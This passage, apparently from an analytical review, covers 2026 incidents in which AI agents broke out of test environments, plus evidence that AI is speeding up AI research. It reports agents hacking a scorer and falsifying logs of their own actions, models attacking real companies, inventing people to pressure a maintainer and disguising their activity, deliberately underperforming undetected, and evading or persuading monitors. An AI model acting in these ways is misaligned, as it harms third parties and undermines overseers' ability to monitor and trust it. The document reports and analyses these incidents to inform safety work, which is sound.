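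Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw in question could not give an attacker control, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. OpenAI (2026) at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Under either account, they were only after a better score. But they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked contained small falsifications.

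Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did, and stopped them. The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19. Earlier warnings included an alarm from a monitoring tool on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could go on.

The most telling episode came in May, two months before the break-in, and involved agents that nobody had told to hack anything. During ordinary training, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, and it tried to get around the block on internet access. A few days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed.

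METR's account is the best available, but the three people who worked on it could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

### Claude in real systems

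The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own records. It found four cases, spanning seven test runs, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
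| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used a password it obtained to enter a security company's database |

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases it found as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised this view in a later, fuller assessment, judging that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

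The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it could see. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and only unmistakable proof made it stop. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the history of the task, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model therefore believed it was in a simulation at least partly because that belief let it continue.

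Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns, although it looks like the best behaved of the four because it stopped by itself in the original run.

Mythos 5 also failed to get money, which matters for survival. It needed a phone number to register an email address and tried to find the money to pay for one, but could not. This slowed the model down but didn't stop it, because it then found a free email service that required no number.

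In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. That is reassuring about those cases but less so about Mythos 5 in general, given its behaviour in a British test in late July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that it had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

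Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Four developers have now had such cases, so a quirk in one company's training is unlikely to explain them.

### What a score of zero can show

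The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to build a test of whether a model stuck on a very hard hacking task will cheat by attacking a prize planted outside that task. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The system card reports 55% for Sol at maximum effort. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts and failed the rest without cheating, which is the right behaviour when a task is too hard.

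OpenAI had not trained Astra on this trap, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is decent evidence that the effect of that training carried over to a new situation. But seeing no violations can't rule out a low rate. If a model's true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 runs would be $0.99^{300}\approx 5\%$, so even 300 clean runs would only just exclude that rate. Over a million such tasks, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 attacks.

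It is also hard to know how far the lesson carries. OpenAI itself warns that the test covers two planted targets in one unusual kind of exercise. On other tests Astra improved without reaching zero:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
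| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The last row works out to about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra. Gooding lists some of these, including one case in which Astra found a password belonging to another service and used it to read colleagues' messages. Astra also searched for passwords more often than Sol, though it received fewer flags overall.

AISI's result is harder to reconcile with the zero. On September 28, UK AISI reported that Astra, the best-behaved model on OpenAI's test, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. How often a model stays within bounds seems to depend a great deal on which bounds are tested, so a single percentage means little.

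Anthropic found the same unevenness over time. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The results therefore don't show what the newer models would do in a real network. Every test of this kind has the same problem, because a realistic test is dangerous to run and a safe one gives the model a reason to think that nothing is at stake.

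Reading a model's written reasoning used to help with this. But OpenAI found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol and can sometimes evade monitoring when told to, though it still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require. One of Anthropic's monitors also raised no alarm when shown the transcript of the real incident with Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

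A model can also misbehave by doing less than it is able to. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as reported by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The model was supposed to be much better than Astra at working without human help.

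"Didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, while deceiving researchers sounds like a serious failure, and an outsider can't tell which it was without the rates. It seems safe to conclude that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which must have been expensive in a month when its rivals were releasing models. It also seems safe to conclude that behaviour doesn't automatically get better with each new version, since the improvement from Sol to Astra did not simply continue into the next one.

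### Warning signs or badly built tests

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from the break-ins. He called the Hugging Face incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and saw Anthropic's cases as the same problem. In his view, the testers told a model to attack something, removed its safeguards and left it a way out, and ordinary security practice would have prevented what followed.

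There are good reasons to believe this. Anthropic thinks that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but OpenAI points out that nobody told the agents what they were allowed to use it for. Some of AISI's instructions also led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic and OpenAI both found that the safeguards in their products would have caught or blocked most of this behaviour.

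But bad test design doesn't explain all of this behaviour. The agent with the spreadsheet hadn't been told to attack anything. In some of the British runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted real people. The agents at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. AISI had good reason to blame its own setup, but it described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

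McKerchar is right about how the harm reached real companies, and Anthropic is right that the models were too willing to cause it. That willingness will matter more as agents do more work. Unlike a hacking exercise, an assistant whose job is to send emails, make payments and log in to other people's systems can't be sealed off, so the company using it has to rely on monitoring and on the assistant's own restraint.

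Little evidence supports the stronger claim that these were early attempts to escape human control. The agents' actions were aimed at finishing their exercises. At OpenAI, their activity died down after many of the test runs ended on July 12, which is not what you'd expect from systems trying to survive. They behaved more like employees who will break any rule to hit a target, and who can do great damage but stop when the target is gone.

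### What would make it severe

The damage from the 2026 break-ins was little more than a nuisance, because the affected companies could repair it themselves. But the same behaviour in a hospital's network could have closed wards, so the break-ins show that a mild threat is possible.

AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. This is limited evidence that none has occurred, because companies have been slow to notice such activity even on their own machines. Anthropic's first search missed its January case, which the company found only in August. Such activity would be even harder to find on a customer's computer, where nobody was keeping full transcripts.

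One such case would not make the threat severe, even if the agent did serious harm, as long as switching it off ended the problem. That judgement should change if an agent in ordinary use, with its normal safeguards on, keeps running on computers its operators don't control after they have tried to stop it. If investigators removed every copy they could find and there were more a week later, the agent would be copying itself faster than people could remove the copies. Existing institutions would then be failing to contain it, whatever it was trying to do.

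## Speeding up AI research

An AI that is good at AI research could bring general intelligence sooner, for example by finding the new method that language models seem to need for lasting memory. It would also leave people less time to prepare for every other danger. If AI progress doubles in speed, four years of improvement in hacking will take two, while health services and power companies still replace their equipment at the old pace.

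Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. It could also weaken a company's control over its own work. Anthropic warned in its IPO documents that as Claude does more of the research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

### From better models to better methods

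*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop through which AI might speed up its own development into three stages. Better models do more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

When a researcher has an idea for training a model more efficiently, an agent can write the code, start a small trial run and plot the results. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up. With AI's help, they try far more of them. But each experiment still needs chips to run on, and only the few ideas that work go into the next model.

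Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers". If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, its multiplier is 2. A model's "effective compute" is the computing power used to train it times all the multipliers found so far.

People still make the most important choices in AI research. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what they wrote.

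### One number for progress

To measure whether progress has sped up, researchers need a scale that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark is no use for this, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves the problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability $C$ and each benchmark's difficulty $D$ together, so that they fit the known scores as well as possible:

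$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The slope $\alpha$ controls how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 160 scores 50%, and one at 170 scores 73%. But going from 190 to 200 raises the score only from 95% to 98%, so a few faulty questions could hide the difference. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

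In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a record at the time. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. This matters because a model can help with research inside the company long before its release. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, warned that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

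Unlike length or weight, neither index has a natural unit. Whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as much progress as one from 160 to 170 depends on assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are, and so does any claim that progress has "doubled".

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and studied benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

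Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates behind this vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
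| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the third row better shows how much uncertainty the benchmarks leave. The 1.9 figure also depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was 25% faster than in that period, the figure would fall to about 1.5.

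METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That counts against the suggestion in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model than the trend would predict. METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

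Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did not want confidential information to help other developers go faster, which is believable, since a list of methods that speed up research would be valuable to any rival. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR knows it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. METR did disclose what kinds of evidence were missing, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

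The published benchmarks make some acceleration of AI research likely, but they do not establish a doubling of its pace. The case for a doubling rests largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which a company can only judge with measurements like these. Zinner describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of that doubling, and progress must seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues. Anthropic clarified that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous.

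The company's public position changed quickly:

| Date (2026) | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| November 2 | Its stock-market filing states that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by July 15 |
| November 9 | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 has not met it |
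| November 10 | Anthropic declares the threshold met, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The August report is harder to defend. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version, which acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2. "Less than 2" was accurate but misleading, since nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%.

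Still, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it does not mean a disaster is close.

Anthropic was right to take its expectations about future models into account, because benchmarks measure finished models and so show faster research only after it has happened. But a decision based on a forecast is even harder to check, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

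The policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models. On November 10 the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress.

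| What speeds up | How much | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times | METR's central estimate is right, and AI is the main cause |
| Discovery of better methods | 2 to 3 times | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate |
| Research labour, at first | 4 to 9 times | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally |
| Research labour today | About 10 times | Each improvement is harder to find than the last |

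The first step follows from the definition of effective compute. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If only methods speed up, they have to supply all the extra progress. Let $s$ be the share of the old progress that came from growing computing power. To double the total, methods must then improve faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

This figure is 2.5 if computing power supplied a third of the old progress, and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

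She then uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. The rate of discovery is proportional to $L^{a}K^{1-a}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is computing power for experiments. If both inputs are equally important, $a=0.5$, so quadrupling labour alone only doubles the rate of discovery. The required increase in labour is the square of the speed-up in methods, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

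The required increase in labour depends heavily on $a$. Labour must grow by a factor of only 2.7 to 4.8 if it matters more than experiments ($a=0.7$), but by a factor of 10 to 39 if experiments matter more ($a=0.3$). The requirement also depends on the starting point. Using METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, and assuming computing power supplied half the old progress, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which requires labour to grow by a factor of about 3.2.

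The final step accounts for easy discoveries running out. Companies used to make up for this partly by hiring. Now that they are using up ideas faster, hiring cannot keep pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra guesses that this brings the figure to about 10, but thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

A tenfold increase in labour here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking, reading and meetings. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes such a gain as one where a company should be equally happy with its AI or with staff who work that much faster without any. In the spring, Redwood Research thought even a fourfold gain was very unlikely.

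Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times in October. But this figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's staff surveys, METR (2026) criticised their small samples and framing, and noted how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, though it added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) used this figure in several economic models, assuming that the code was as good as before, and found in every model that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

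A simple calculation gives reason to doubt the tenfold figure. If AI did a share $f$ of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to do 90% of the old workload. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, which by this formula gives a gain of only about 1.35 times. The true gain is surely larger, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead and makes new experiments worth trying, but it would have to be far larger to reach ten. Cotra's calculation is better evidence that doubling progress would be remarkable than that researchers are already ten times as productive.

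### What Google and OpenAI report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. This is the best evidence against a general acceleration, because Google also uses AI to write most of its production code.

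Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International. The situation may have changed in the weeks between, or he may have used the term loosely for any help from AI. The October index is more informative than an interview about successful products.

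According to OpenAI's September figures, by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. OpenAI also reported that researchers were running more experiments per person than ever before. Some teams noticed fewer colleagues coming to them for technical help, and one stopped holding its help sessions.

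None of these figures measures progress directly. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach still adds a workday to the total, and OpenAI's computing power also grew, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

In November, the company published a more direct measure, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is strong evidence that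 something has improved at OpenAI, but predicting code is only one part of a model's ability, and the data alone can't show whether AI made the discoveries that led to the faster fall.

### Shorter timelines or an intelligence explosion

AI can greatly speed up research long before it can do all of it. METR (2026) thinks Mythos 5.2 probably cannot fully automate AI research, although the model is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. In June, METR had judged Mythos 5 unlikely to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. At Anthropic, AI working alone could not yet make a major contribution to the parts of model training that matter most, but researchers did see "signs of life".

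Some parts of AI research suit AI very well, such as making training code run faster, where anyone can time the result. Tom's Hardware reports that on Anthropic's test of this, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast less than a year later. Choosing which experiments to run on scarce chips is harder to score, and METR still finds models weak at tasks that call for such judgement.

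Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's investigation. One is that full automation will come sooner. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (an "intelligence explosion").

Suppose each new generation of models used to take 12 months, and full automation cuts the next one to 6. If better AI only makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, later generations will also take 6 months each, so progress will be twice as fast but steady. If each generation instead halves the time needed for the next, they will take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of generations will take less than a year in total. In practice, the time needed to run experiments and train models would slow this down at some point, but people disagree about when.

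Davidson finds the evidence for earlier automation strong and the evidence for an explosion moderate. He is now much more confident in the first stage of his loop, because a moderate rise in ability seems to have produced a great deal of research labour. If progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, a shortage of chips for experiments cannot be limiting research as severely as some economists thought, though it could later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

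The faster progress is evidence for an explosion even if AI did not cause it. In that case, something else made improvements easier to find, perhaps better reinforcement learning methods. That would strengthen the last stage of the loop, in which research effort turns into better models.

Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion, and he thinks society couldn't handle that pace.

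### Forecasts and how to test them

Forecast dates for full automation of AI research have moved earlier during 2026. In February, Thomas Kwa used a simple model, included in METR's *Notes*, to predict 99% automation in about 2032. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. In November, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Todd's forecast and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

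These extrapolations deserve caution, because the last part of a job to be automated is usually the hardest. But forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress more often than they have overestimated it. For example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it has reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would still work under human supervision, so it would not fully automate AI research.

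The companies are also calling for limits on the process they are speeding up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules as well as voluntary slowdowns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive goes further and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

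Such limits would have to cover all of a company's computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the number of chips it assigned to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

The simplest way to test the forecasts with public data is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Starting from 174 in November 2026, the best score would reach about 188 a year later at the old rate of 14 points a year, and about 202 at twice that rate. A score well above 202 would suggest that the acceleration is causing further acceleration. One model would not be enough to distinguish these cases, and companies may keep their best models private, but a year of releases from several companies should be enough to distinguish the first two.

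Contests with fixed rules, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, offer another test. In the speedrun, people and agents compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and METR has classified which improvements came from people and which from agents. If AI could do the whole job, agents should find most of the important improvements without human suggestions. Success would be weaker evidence about research on the largest models, where each experiment costs far more.

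Companies could settle more of the dispute by regularly publishing how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of ability and how much of their research AI completes without human help. The first figure would show whether methods are improving faster, and the second would help show whether AI is the reason. Anthropic has a fair case for hiding its methods, but publishing a total six months late would help competitors much less. OpenAI has already published a loss curve that showed its rate of progress without explaining how it achieved it.
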